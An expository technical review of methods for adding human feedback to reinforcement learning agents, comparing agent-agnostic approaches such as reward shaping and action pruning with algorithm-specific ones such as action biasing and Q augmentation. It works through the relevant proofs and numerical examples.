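# The performance cost of agent-agnostic feedback compared with algorithm-specific integration

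## What the methods add human feedback to, and what each must know about the learner

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent might steer a simulated car, place Tetris pieces or move a robot arm. A designer specifies the reward, and the agent needs many attempts, often thousands, to learn how to earn it. A person watching can usually tell much sooner whether an action was good or bad. Since at least the 1990s, researchers have built systems in which that person signals approval or disapproval, by a key press or a spoken word, and the agent learns from the signal.

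Agent-agnostic methods leave the learning algorithm alone and alter only what passes between it and its surroundings, for instance by adding a bonus to the reward whenever the person approves. They need no access to the algorithm, so the same method works with any learner. Algorithm-specific methods change the algorithm's own estimates, its choice of action or its rule for learning. Agent-agnostic methods are easier to build and reuse, but their designers can't take advantage of knowledge about a particular algorithm. The question is whether the agent therefore learns more slowly or ends up behaving worse.

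### The learning loop

At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a, and the environment returns a numerical reward r and the next state s′. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

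Many algorithms keep an action value Q(s, a) for each state and action: an estimate of the return that follows from taking a in s. After every step they move that estimate a little towards what has just happened. Q-learning does it like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the learning rate, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and the bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence. SARSA, the algorithm in most of the early experiments with human feedback, differs in one term:

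Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

In SARSA, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next. SARSA is therefore "on-policy" and estimates the value of the agent's current behaviour, while Q-learning is "off-policy" and estimates the value of the best behaviour even when the agent does something else. This difference matters once a person starts choosing some of the actions. Either algorithm can act greedily, taking the action with the highest value, or ε-greedily, taking a random action with a small probability ε and the greedy one otherwise.

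Other learners have no table or network of action values Q(s, a) to which human feedback could be added. A policy-gradient learner directly adjusts the parameters w of its policy so that actions followed by a high return G become more probable. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) give the update of the REINFORCE algorithm as w ← w + γᵗ G ∇ ln π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of the action under the policy and t is the time step. They describe an actor-critic learner as having a second component, the critic, which estimates one value per state and whose temporal-difference error is used to update the policy.

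### Environment reward and human reward

Human feedback can help when the environment reward is sparse and delayed, as in chess. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) describes a typical set-up in which a win earns +1, a loss −1 and every other move 0. This reward is sparse because almost every move earns 0, whether it is good or bad, and delayed because the agent learns nothing from it until the game ends. But the reward is correct by definition, because together with the rules of the environment it determines what counts as optimal behaviour.

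With human reward, by contrast, a trainer who sees a bad move knows roughly where it will lead and can condense that knowledge into one number by pressing a "bad" key within a second or so. But people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Knox and Stone also suspect, but have not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so that the same action earns praise early on and nothing later.

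TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", is the method that most of the later comparisons start from. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, treat the trainer's key presses as labels and fit a model to them by regression, the ordinary supervised kind. The result is the human-reward model, written Ĥ(s, a), which predicts how much approval an action would get in a state. On each time step the algorithm

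1. reads the human reward h received since the last step;
2. if h is not zero, computes the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the previous state and action, and adjusts the model to shrink it;
3. observes the new state and takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

TAMER makes no update when the trainer gives no feedback, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be content with the agent as it is. It chooses the next action with the highest predicted approval, without summing over future steps, on the assumption that the trainer has already taken the long run into account.

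The trainer's reaction time complicates the second step. One of the two test tasks was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, with a reward of −1 for each time step. The car took an action about every 150 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to label each one separately. TAMER therefore spreads the feedback from each key press over the recent time steps, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was responding to each one. For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone assumed a reaction time anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds.

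Agents trained this way learned fast and then levelled off. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. A genetic algorithm from earlier work, which searched over policies without human help, peaked at 586,103 lines per game, but it took 3,000 games and made almost no progress in the first 500. In Mountain Car, with 19 trainers, the average TAMER agent beat a well-tuned SARSA agent for the first five episodes (attempts at the task), after which the two were comparable. TAMER ignores the environment reward, so the trainer's judgement limits how well the agent can perform. This is the reason for combining the two signals, so that human feedback speeds up early learning while the environment reward determines final performance.

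### Four ways to add the human-reward model

In 2010, Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining an already trained Ĥ with SARSA. Four worked well enough to be included in a second round of experiments, and Knox and Stone (2012) named them in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*. In all four, a combination weight β sets how strongly the human signal counts.

**Reward shaping** changes the reward before the learner receives it:

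R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

**Q augmentation** changes the action values wherever the learner uses them, both when it picks an action and when it computes the temporal-difference error:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)

**Action biasing** uses the same sum only for picking the action, and leaves the update as it was:

a = argmax [Q(s, a) + β Ĥ(s, a)]

Under **control sharing**, the agent has probability min(β, 1) of taking the action with the highest Ĥ(s, a). Otherwise, it chooses an action in its usual way.

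Only the environment reward defines success in these experiments, so the human signal has to fade. For every method except Q augmentation, Knox and Stone shrank β after each episode. In the 2010 experiments they multiplied it by 0.98, which leaves about 13% of the starting weight after 100 episodes. Q augmentation kept a constant weight. (Najar and Chetouani's survey describes β as a decaying weight in that formula too, which does not match the original experiments.)

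Some of the other four candidates of 2010 change more of the learner's internals. One trained the action values to imitate Ĥ before learning began, another added Ĥ to the features from which the learner computes its values, and a third gave the learner an extra action that meant "do what TAMER would do". The fourth turned Ĥ into a function of the state alone and rewarded the learner for changes in that function. This was an attempt at potential-based shaping, the only form of reward shaping proven to leave the optimal policy unchanged.

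Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*, place reward shaping and action biasing at two ends of one scale, which is how far ahead the learner adds up human reward. If the learner receives R + Ĥ as its reward (leaving out the weight), the value it learns is Q = Q_R + Q_H, where Q_R is the discounted sum of future environment rewards and Q_H the discounted sum of future human rewards. If the human part has its own discount factor and that factor is zero, Q_H reduces to Ĥ(s, a), and the greedy choice is the action with the highest Q_R + Ĥ, which is action biasing. Under reward shaping, praise for one action also raises the value of the actions that led up to it, whether or not the trainer had those in mind, while action biasing confines the praise to the action that earned it.

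### The black-box interface

So far "outside" and "inside" have been loose words. Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, give them an exact sense. They write the agent as a function

L : S × R → A

which takes a state and a reward and returns an action. The function may have memory and may be random, but nobody looks inside it. Between agent and environment sits a "protocol program" P with the same inputs and outputs. P can call the agent, consult the human, and rewrite whatever passes through. To the environment, P looks like an agent.

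Such a program can alter the states the agent observes, the rewards it receives, the actions it sends out, or any combination of these, which makes seven families of methods. Reward shaping is the simplest case. The program computes a new reward from the state, the old reward and the human's opinion, gives it to the agent, and passes on the agent's next action unchanged. Action pruning uses several channels. The program stops a bad action before it reaches the environment, then sends the agent a penalty and an unchanged state. Training in a simulator also fits, because the program can keep the agent away from the real environment until the human judges it ready. The interface rules out any method that depends on knowing the agent's algorithm, its representation of the task, its prior knowledge or its settings.

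Abel and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that knows nothing of the protocol cannot ask the human an informative question. It also has no model of how the human arrives at advice, so it cannot give less weight to a careless adviser or more to a reliable one. Similarly, a human who does not know what the agent has already learned, or how it explores, cannot pick the most useful thing to say. Abel and colleagues accept that explicit assumptions about the learner "can enable more powerful teaching protocols". Their example of a method that makes such assumptions is Advise, which treats feedback as evidence about which action is best and which its designers built around a Bayesian form of Q-learning.

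Abel and colleagues defend agent-agnostic protocols on engineering grounds. A method designed for one type of algorithm may do badly with another, and researchers have to rebuild it by hand each time. They tend to try many algorithms on a hard problem, some of which learn a value function while others learn a policy or a model of the environment. A protocol that does not depend on the learner's internals can be used with all of them without being rebuilt, and it keeps the design modular as the learner and the protocol grow more complicated. These arguments concern convenience and breadth. They do not imply that the agent learns as fast as it would with an agent-specific method, and Abel and colleagues did not run an experiment comparing the two.

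Measured against this interface, the four formulas come apart:

| Method | What it reads | What it changes | Does it need action values? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | States and actions as they pass, to compute Ĥ | The reward channel | No |
| Control sharing | States, to compute Ĥ | The action channel; the learner must also receive the action that was executed | No |
| Action biasing | The learner's action values | The learner's choice of action | Yes |
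| Q augmentation | The learner's action values | The learner's choice of action and its update rule | Yes |

Control sharing is hard to classify. A program outside the agent can easily swap one action for another, but the function L takes in only a state and a reward, which don't show that a swap took place. Without further information, the learner would credit the outcome to the action it had proposed. In Knox and Stone's version, the learner instead "observes and updates as if it were making the choice", so it must be able to receive the substituted action. This requires slightly more than a pure black box allows, but much less than access to the learner's value function.

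It also suits some learners better than others. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey of methods that replace an agent's unsafe actions, lists the options for what the learner should record: its own action with a penalty, the substitute with the reward that followed, or both. Training on the substitute updates the learner with an action that its current policy did not produce. Off-policy learners such as Q-learning are designed for this, unlike on-policy learners. SARSA, which is on-policy, can still be trained this way, as in Knox and Stone's experiments, but it then learns the values of the shared behaviour, which approach those of the agent's own policy only as the human's share of control shrinks.

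Knox and Stone wanted tools that apply easily to any algorithm that learns a Q-function, and they required the combination methods to work however Q and Ĥ are represented, whether by a table, a linear model or something else. All four methods are general in that sense, but this is a weaker claim than the one Abel and colleagues make. Action biasing works with any learner whose action values are accessible, and Knox and Stone say that their analysis does not extend to algorithms that search over policies directly.

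Najar and Chetouani sort the methods another way, by the stage of learning at which advice enters: the reward, the value function, the policy or the final decision. Reward shaping belongs to the first stage, Q augmentation to the second, and action biasing and control sharing to the third, a family known as policy shaping. This classification is easy to confuse with sorting methods by how much access they need to the learner, but methods at the same stage can differ in access. Control sharing can sit almost wholly outside the learner, while action biasing has to read the learner's values. So if action biasing beats reward shaping in an experiment, the reason may be that it uses the learner's values, or that acting on choices works better than acting on rewards, in which case an outside method could act on choices too.

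### A one-step example

A machine with two levers illustrates the difference in speed. Each pull is a complete task, so there are no future rewards to discount and the update is Q ← Q + 0.1 (r − Q). The first lever always gives a reward of 4.5 and the second always gives 5. The learner starts with the wrong estimates, 5 for the first and 4 for the second, and always pulls the lever with the higher estimate.

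Without help, the learner keeps pulling the first lever. It receives 4.5 each time, so it lowers its estimate from 5 to 4.95, then to 4.905, and so on towards 4.5. The estimate never comes near 4, so the learner never tries the second lever, which is better, and loses half a point on every pull.

Now suppose a trainer correctly favors the second lever, with Ĥ = −1 for the first lever, Ĥ = +1 for the second, and β = 1. Under action biasing, the learner compares 5 − 1 = 4 with 4 + 1 = 5 and pulls the second lever at once. Under reward shaping, it still compares 5 with 4, because shaping changes only rewards it has already received. It pulls the first lever and receives 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, which lowers its estimate to 4.85, and a second pull lowers it to 4.715. The estimate is 4.02 after ten pulls and 3.97 after eleven. Since 3.97 is below 4, the learner then switches, having pulled the worse lever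 eleven times because the feedback reached it only through the reward.

A heavier weight shortens the delay, to five pulls for reward shaping with β = 2. Both methods need β above 0.5 to change this learner's behavior, so they differ only in how long they take.

Control sharing with β = 1 also pulls the second lever immediately, and the reward is 5. If the learner receives a record that the second lever replaced its own choice, it raises its estimate for that lever from 4 to 4.1. Without that record, it credits the 5 to the first lever, whose estimate is already 5. The error is then zero, so neither estimate changes, however long the trainer keeps helping.

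The methods in this toy example also differ in what happens when the trainer leaves. Under action biasing, if the trainer leaves abruptly after six pulls, the learner's own estimate for the second lever has reached only 4.47, while its estimate for the first is still an untested 5. The learner goes back to the first lever, which pays 4.5, and stays there because 4.5 is better than 4.47. If β instead shrinks by 2% a pull, the learner never goes back, because its own estimate for the second lever rises faster than the trainer's support shrinks. Under reward shaping, the trainer can leave as soon as the learner has switched, because shaping has pushed the first lever's estimate down to 3.97, below any estimate the second lever will have. This is convenient when the trainer is right, but it leaves the learner with a false value for the first lever, and a mistaken trainer would leave the same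 kind of error.

With Q augmentation, the learner pulls the second lever immediately, but its own estimate of that lever's value stays at 4. The augmented value is 4 + 1 = 5 and the reward is also 5, so there is no error to learn from. If the weight is removed, the learner returns to the first lever on the next pull. In this example, at least, the method depends on the constant weight that Knox and Stone gave it.

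The example favors human feedback because the trainer is correct and the learner never explores. An ε-greedy learner would eventually find the second lever without help. The example also has only one step, so it doesn't show how shaped rewards spread back to earlier actions in a longer task.

### Measures of cost

What "costs performance" means depends on the measure, and the studies use three.

*Cumulative reward* is the environment reward the agent collects over a whole run. Slow learning lowers it, which is why many studies use it to measure sample efficiency, meaning how little experience a learner needs to perform well. Over the first 100 pulls of the example, action biasing collects 500, reward shaping 494.5 and the unaided learner 450.

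*Final performance* is the environment reward per episode at the end of training. Reward shaping and action biasing both score 5 per pull on this measure, which doesn't count the eleven wasted pulls. An outside method can thus be worse on the first measure and equal on the second. A method can also do better on the first and worse on the second, if it gives quick early gains but then holds the agent at the trainer's level.

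Both measures count only environment reward, not human approval, as they must if that reward defines the task. The result still depends on the length of the run, since a gap that closes within 100 episodes is large in a run of 150 but hardly noticeable in one of 5,000. In 2010 Knox and Stone ran 500 episodes of Mountain Car, averaging over all of them for cumulative reward and over the last 100 for final performance. They counted a method as successful if it beat both SARSA alone and TAMER alone on either measure. In 2012 they required both measures for full success, and they measured final performance over the last ten episodes in Mountain Car and the last five in another task.

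The third measure is the *amount of human feedback*, which studies report far less consistently. In the 2010 experiments, the trainers had finished before the 500 episodes began, so the learning curve does not include their work. In the experiments by Knox and colleagues, two of the authors were the trainers and stepped in for ten episodes out of 500. Abel and colleagues used a program in place of a person, and it could intervene at every step without tiring. Two methods with the same learning curve may therefore require very different amounts of a person's time, which trainers may not be willing to give. Most of the Tetris trainers in the 2009 study had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could make the agent any better.

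## What can be proved about shaping rewards, values and actions

In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for making progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, which earned the bonus again on every lap. Adding human reward to the environment reward carries the same risk, because a learner that receives only the sum cannot distinguish the task reward from the hints. For one kind of bonus, however, one proof shows that this risk disappears, and another shows that adding the bonus from outside works exactly as well as building the same knowledge into the learner.

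### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the environment reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a clearly more promising state and loses by moving back. Over three steps, with each bonus discounted like any other reward, the bonuses add up to

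[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. As the run gets longer, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks towards zero, as long as the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1. That leaves only −Φ(s₀), which the agent's actions cannot change. Every action value in a state s therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best and riding in circles earns nothing extra.

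When an episode ends, no later step cancels the last potential, so the potential of the final state has to be zero. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this includes the state in which a time limit cuts an episode short. Otherwise the agent gets extra reward for being in a high-potential state when time runs out.

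Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that potential differences are the only bonuses guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged without further knowledge of the environment's transitions and rewards. A program outside the learner can easily compute them because it has access to both states. It must use the learner's γ, which Abel and colleagues treat as part of the task, although engineers often tune it together with the learner.

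### Shaping as a choice of starting values

A bonus can change how quickly an agent finds the best policy without changing which policy is best. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that for a Q-learner that keeps its values in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the initial Q-values.

Take two such learners. One receives the bonus and starts with values Q₀(s, a). The other receives no bonus but starts with Q₀(s, a) + Φ(s). Give both the same experience: action a in state s, reward r, next state s′. Suppose that so far both tables have changed by the same amounts, written Δ(s, a). This is true at the start, when all the changes are zero. The temporal-difference error of the shaped learner is

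r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Δ(s, a)

and that of the other learner is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′) + Δ(s′, a′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s) − Δ(s, a)

Because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, it comes out of the maximum as γΦ(s′), and the two errors are equal. Both tables then change by the same amount again, and the same argument applies to every later step.

Suppose γ = 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, Φ(s) = 2, Φ(s′) = 3 and r = 0. The shaped learner's table starts at zero. Its bonus is 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its value for the action rises from 0 to 0.35. The other learner's values start at 2 in s and 3 in s′. Its error is also 0.9 × 3 − 2 = 0.7, so its value for the action rises from 2 to 2.35. In both tables, the action's value is now 0.35 higher than the values of the untried actions in the same state.

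The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state. Greedy, ε-greedy and softmax selection (which picks higher-valued actions with higher probability) depend only on the differences between action values. The two learners therefore choose actions in the same way, have the same experiences with the same probabilities, and collect the same reward throughout learning. Wiewiora extends the result to SARSA and to versions of both algorithms that spread each error over recently visited states.

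In this case, sending the bonuses from outside loses no cumulative reward or final performance compared with setting the learner's starting values. Someone without access to the table can send the bonuses and get the same agent. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values when possible, because it is simpler. But the proof compares shaping only with that method, and a designer with full access to the learner could use Φ in other ways.

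### The learner's own starting values

Wiewiora pointed out that if shaping only changes the starting values, its benefit must depend on what those values were before. When values start below their true level, the time an agent needs to find a goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. When they start too high, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so the agent moves on to untried ones. In a deterministic environment, the time to reach a goal then grows only polynomially.

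Müller and Kudenko show how much this matters even with a perfect potential. They set Φ to the optimal value of each state, so that the best action always earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action earns less. The agent had to cross a grid of 25 by 25 squares. With all action values starting at 0 it learned quickly. With values starting at 1 or at −1 it had not converged after 100,000 steps. (A start 0.01 away from zero did best. The paper prints it as +0.01, though its argument calls for a value just below zero.)

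The first update explains the failures. If all values equal Q_init, trying an action raises its value only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. With γ = 0.95 and Q_init = 1, this threshold is 0.05, so a good action that earns 0 loses value and the agent tries all the others. With the same γ and Q_init = −1, the threshold is −0.05, so even a slightly bad action can gain value, and the agent may settle on it because it tried that one first.

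Their remedy adds a constant to the potential of every non-terminal state, chosen so that each ordinary step earns an extra

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

where r is the usual environment reward per step. In grid experiments with a reward only at the goal, and starting values of −1, 0 and 1, the agent reached the optimal policy within 250,000 steps only when b matched the starting value. In a second version every step cost 1, and there the remedy had a side effect. With γ = 0.95 and a starting value of 0, the formula lowers every non-terminal potential by 20, so the step that ends an episode brings an extra 20, even if it ends because time ran out. Some runs converged very quickly and others got stuck returning to the square where an earlier episode had stopped.

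The correction goes through the reward channel, but its formula contains Q_init, which an agent-agnostic program doesn't know. With deep networks, nobody knows it precisely. Müller and Kudenko found initial outputs between about −1 and 1, and these can drift before the agent visits a given state. They therefore corrected only for the constant reward per step. In Cart Pole, where the agent keeps a pole upright on a moving cart, shaping with a shift of zero or below beat learning without shaping, but any shift above zero kept performance close to zero. Mountain Car was even more sensitive to the choice of shift.

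Discounting causes a smaller problem with any smoothly varying potential, because it penalizes slow progress. When γ = 0.95, a step that raises a potential of 1 by less than about 0.053 earns a negative bonus.

A potential estimated from people's behaviour can also rank states in the wrong order. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, describe a walking robot for which being stable is worth 5.5 and being unstable 5.0. Estimates from recordings of an incompetent demonstrator, who reacted to things the recordings do not show, were −42 for stable and −23 for unstable. Using these estimates as a potential penalizes the robot by 19 points for regaining its balance. The optimal policy is unchanged, but the robot first has to unlearn the effect of the penalty. Li and colleagues instead compute an upper bound on each state's value that holds despite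 the hidden information.

Li and colleagues then prove a bound on regret, the total reward a learner loses relative to the optimal policy while it learns. Their learner is optimistic, meaning it adds an exploration bonus to the value of actions it has seldom tried. The bound is better with the shaped reward than without it, and they believe this is the first such result for potential-based shaping in learners that explore online without a model of the environment. The gains can be large in principle. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) analyses a chain of states described by two size parameters. With both set to 10, its formulas give at least 1,023 samples for learning from the environment reward alone, 220 with an exploration bonus, and at most 22 when the agent also gets a shaping reward that marks the best next action.

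Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, proved their regret bound for an algorithm that is given a rough estimate of each state's optimal value, correct to within a known factor. The algorithm uses this estimate to scale its exploration bonuses and cap its own value estimates. The regret then depends mainly on the states that the estimate cannot rule out. In a maze where the agent starts in the middle, a good estimate removes half the maze from the search. A program outside the learner could count visits and send scaled bonuses, but it could not cap the learner's value estimates. As Halconruy (2025) notes in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, the analysis assumes a sufficiently accurate estimate, which would be hard for a human trainer to provide.

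These bounds compare learners that have a hint with learners that have none, whereas Wiewiora's proof compares the same hint used inside and outside the learning algorithm. The bounds therefore can't be used to measure how much performance is lost by keeping the hint outside. Gupta and colleagues' result does suggest where a loss might come from, because their proof uses an operation that the black-box interface provides no way to perform.

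### Where the equivalence stops

Wiewiora's proof requires the learner to store its values in a table, where each update changes only one entry. In a neural network, each update changes many values at once. Training the network to output Φ before learning begins changes its weights, and therefore the effect of every later update, so it stops matching a network trained with shaping rewards. Adding Φ to the network's output as a fixed term restores the match, but requires access to the learner. The mismatch caused by pretraining is not evidence against shaping from outside the learner. Wiewiora suggests that shaping may even have an advantage with continuous states, because a potential can be any function of the state, including one that the learner's own representation cannot express.

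A policy-gradient learner such as REINFORCE has no values to initialise. The potentials of later states cancel in the return, so the bonuses lower the return from step t by Φ(sₜ), whichever action the agent takes. The probabilities of the actions in a state always sum to 1, so subtracting a number that depends only on the state changes the noise in the updates but not their average. A good potential can reduce that noise, but it can't direct early exploration towards the goal as it does in Q-learning. An actor-critic learner with a tabular critic is closer to Wiewiora's case, because starting the critic's state values at Φ produces the same errors as sending the bonuses, and hence the same policy updates.

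The most serious obstacle for human feedback is that people approve of actions rather than giving potentials. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows how approval can be lost when it is converted into a potential. Suppose an expert likes action a in states s₁ and s₂ and gives both pairs a potential of 1. If a leads from s₁ to s₂, then without discounting the agent's bonus for taking a is 1 − 1 = 0, even though the expert likes that action. Knox and Stone's attempt to turn Ĥ into a state potential was among the four methods they dropped in 2010.

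Adding the approval unchanged brings back the bicycle problem. Harutyunyan and colleagues placed an agent in the top left corner of a 20 by 20 grid with the goal at the bottom right, and gave it a reward of 1 for every move right or down, with γ = 0.99. Stepping right and left forever earns a discounted return of about 50, compared with about 33 for walking straight to the goal, even counting a reward of 1 on arrival. Over 100 episodes, the agent with the added reward got worse.

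### Potentials over actions

Since advice is usually about actions, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, let the potential depend on the action too. In their look-ahead advice the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The terms cancel along a trajectory as before and leave −Φ(s, a). But this remainder differs from one action to another, so the learned values no longer rank the actions correctly. An action with a high potential looks worse than it is. To undo this, the agent has to choose the action with the highest Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a), which means changing how it selects actions.

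A program that controls only the reward cannot make the correction at the moment of choice. Abel and colleagues remark that for any shaping function, including this one, some protocol produces the same rewards, but this leaves out that correction. Timing is also a problem, because the bonus depends on a′, which the learner in their interface picks only after receiving the reward.

Look-ahead advice turns out to be a method from the previous section under another name. Put βĤ in place of Φ, and the error of a SARSA learner with look-ahead advice is

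r + γ[Q(s′, a′) + βĤ(s′, a′)] − [Q(s, a) + βĤ(s, a)]

This is the error that Q augmentation computes, and both methods choose actions using the same sum. Knox and Stone state the equivalence for finite sets of states and actions and for policies that do not change when a constant is added to all the values in a state.

The formula also shows that Q augmentation makes little use of its access to the learner. The sum Q + βĤ changes exactly as an ordinary SARSA table would if it had started at Q₀ + βĤ. The trainer's feedback therefore acts as an initial estimate, and its influence fades with experience. Removing Ĥ later subtracts βĤ from values that were learned with it included, which is why the learner with the two levers went back to the worse lever.

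### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to let people state their advice as an ordinary reward, R†(s, a), and have the agent work out a suitable potential. Their dynamic potential-based advice keeps a second value table Φ, which learns from the advice with its sign reversed:

Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + η[−R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)]

where η is a learning rate. The shaping bonus is γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a), with the most recent estimates. Once Φ has settled, its average error is zero, so on average the bonus equals R†. The agent receives the advice it was meant to receive, in the form of a potential difference.

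To justify the guarantee, Harutyunyan and colleagues summed the bonuses from the start of a run and found that the learned values differ from the true ones by Φ₀, the initial potential. They concluded that ordinary greedy action selection is safe if Φ starts at zero. In tests with helpful advice, the method learned the grid task much faster than an unaided learner. Over 50 runs, it balanced the pole reliably after about 30 episodes, ahead of three other reward-shaping methods. The discount factor was tuned separately for each method.

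The two claims don't fit together. If the bonus equals R† on average, the learner is solving the task with R† added, which is the same problem that made the bicycle agent ride in circles. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identifies the mistake. The sum that leaves Φ₀ is right only for the first state and action of the run. For an action taken at time t, the sum starts at t and leaves Φₜ, which is no longer zero. To recover the optimal policy, the agent must choose actions by Q + Φₜ.

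A test of the original and corrected methods used a two-by-two grid and an adviser who rewarded every move away from the goal. Across 50 runs, the original method did not converge to the shortest route, even with more exploration. The corrected method did. But when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected method learned more slowly than a SARSA agent with no advice.

The reward channel adds the discounted sum of future advice to Q, and the correction subtracts the same sum when the agent chooses an action. Once Q and Φ have settled, the advice has no effect, which makes the corrected method safe but also removes any benefit from the advice. Before then, Behboudian and colleagues explain, the latest Φ is usually further from its starting value than the older values that shaped Q, so the agent subtracts more than it has received.

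Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the environment reward as it is. One table learns Q from that reward, a second learns Φ from the advice as above, and the agent picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner. PIES found the best route with the bad adviser. When the advice was good, it beat both plain SARSA and the corrected method in the 20 by 20 grid and in Cart Pole.

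PIES is algorithm-specific because it uses action values and changes how the agent chooses actions. SARSA's update is linear, so if both tables use the same learning rate and ξ stays at 1, Q − Φ changes exactly as a single table would if it learned from R + R†. While the advice is at full strength, PIES therefore behaves the same as an agent that simply adds the advice to its reward. The separate tables help when the advice ends, because PIES can drop the second one, whereas the shaped learner has mixed the advice into its only table and must unlearn it through experience. It will eventually do so if it keeps exploring, because SARSA can start from any values. Both methods therefore have the guarantee in the limit, but PIES avoids the time spent unlearning.

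Behboudian and colleagues did not measure that loss in performance, because they compared PIES with the corrected method and with unaided SARSA but not with plain reward shaping. They also chose how fast ξ falls based on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, it reached zero in 5 episodes with the bad adviser and 50 with the good one. In practice, a trainer rarely knows how good the advice is. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) objects that a fixed schedule can waste samples on bad advice and give good advice too little time.

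### A bound for blocking actions

Action pruning restricts an agent's choices from outside the agent, and Abel and colleagues prove that a teacher with imperfect knowledge can use it safely. The teacher's estimate Q_H of the optimal action values Q* is off by at most δ for every action in every state. The program blocks every action whose estimate is more than 2δ below the teacher's highest estimate in that state.

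The best action a* always survives. For any other action b,

Q_H(s, a*) ≥ Q*(s, a*) − δ ≥ Q*(s, b) − δ ≥ Q_H(s, b) − 2δ

so the estimate for a* is never more than 2δ below the highest. And an action a that the program permits cannot be very bad:

Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_H(s, a) − δ ≥ Q_H(s, a*) − 3δ ≥ Q*(s, a*) − 4δ

Each permitted action is at most 4δ below the best one.

Abel and colleagues state the result more strongly. They write that the value of the agent's whole policy is never more than 4δ below the optimum, whatever the agent has or hasn't learned. The proof does not support this. Q*(s, a) is the value of taking a once and acting optimally ever after, while a poor learner can make a permitted mistake at every step. The loss of a policy π from state s is the loss from its present action plus the discounted loss from the next state on:

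V*(s) − V^π(s) = [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] + γ[V*(s′) − V^π(s′)]

averaged over the possible next states. The first bracket is at most 4δ. Applying the same step again and again gives at most 4δ(1 + γ + γ² + …), which is 4δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 40 and not 4.

A task with one state shows that the loss can be that large. One action gives a reward of 4, the other gives 0, and both lead back to the same state. With γ = 0.9, the optimal values are 40 for the first action and 0 + 0.9 × 40 = 36 for the second. A teacher whose estimates are off by 1 may value them at 39 and 37. The gap is then 2, so the program permits both. An agent that always takes the second action has a return of 0, compared with 40 for an optimal agent, so the guarantee allows a loss equal to the entire value of the task.

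The first half of the theorem matters more for a learner that keeps learning. Since the best action stays available, pruning need not lower final performance, and it may speed up learning by removing bad options. This holds only if the designer knows δ. Suppose the best action is worth 10.5 and the next best 10, but the teacher estimates them at 9.5 and 11, so each estimate is off by 1. A designer who believes the error is 0.5 blocks every action the teacher values below 10, which permanently removes the best action. A learner can correct a misleading potential through experience, but it can't learn that a blocked action is good because it never gets to try it.

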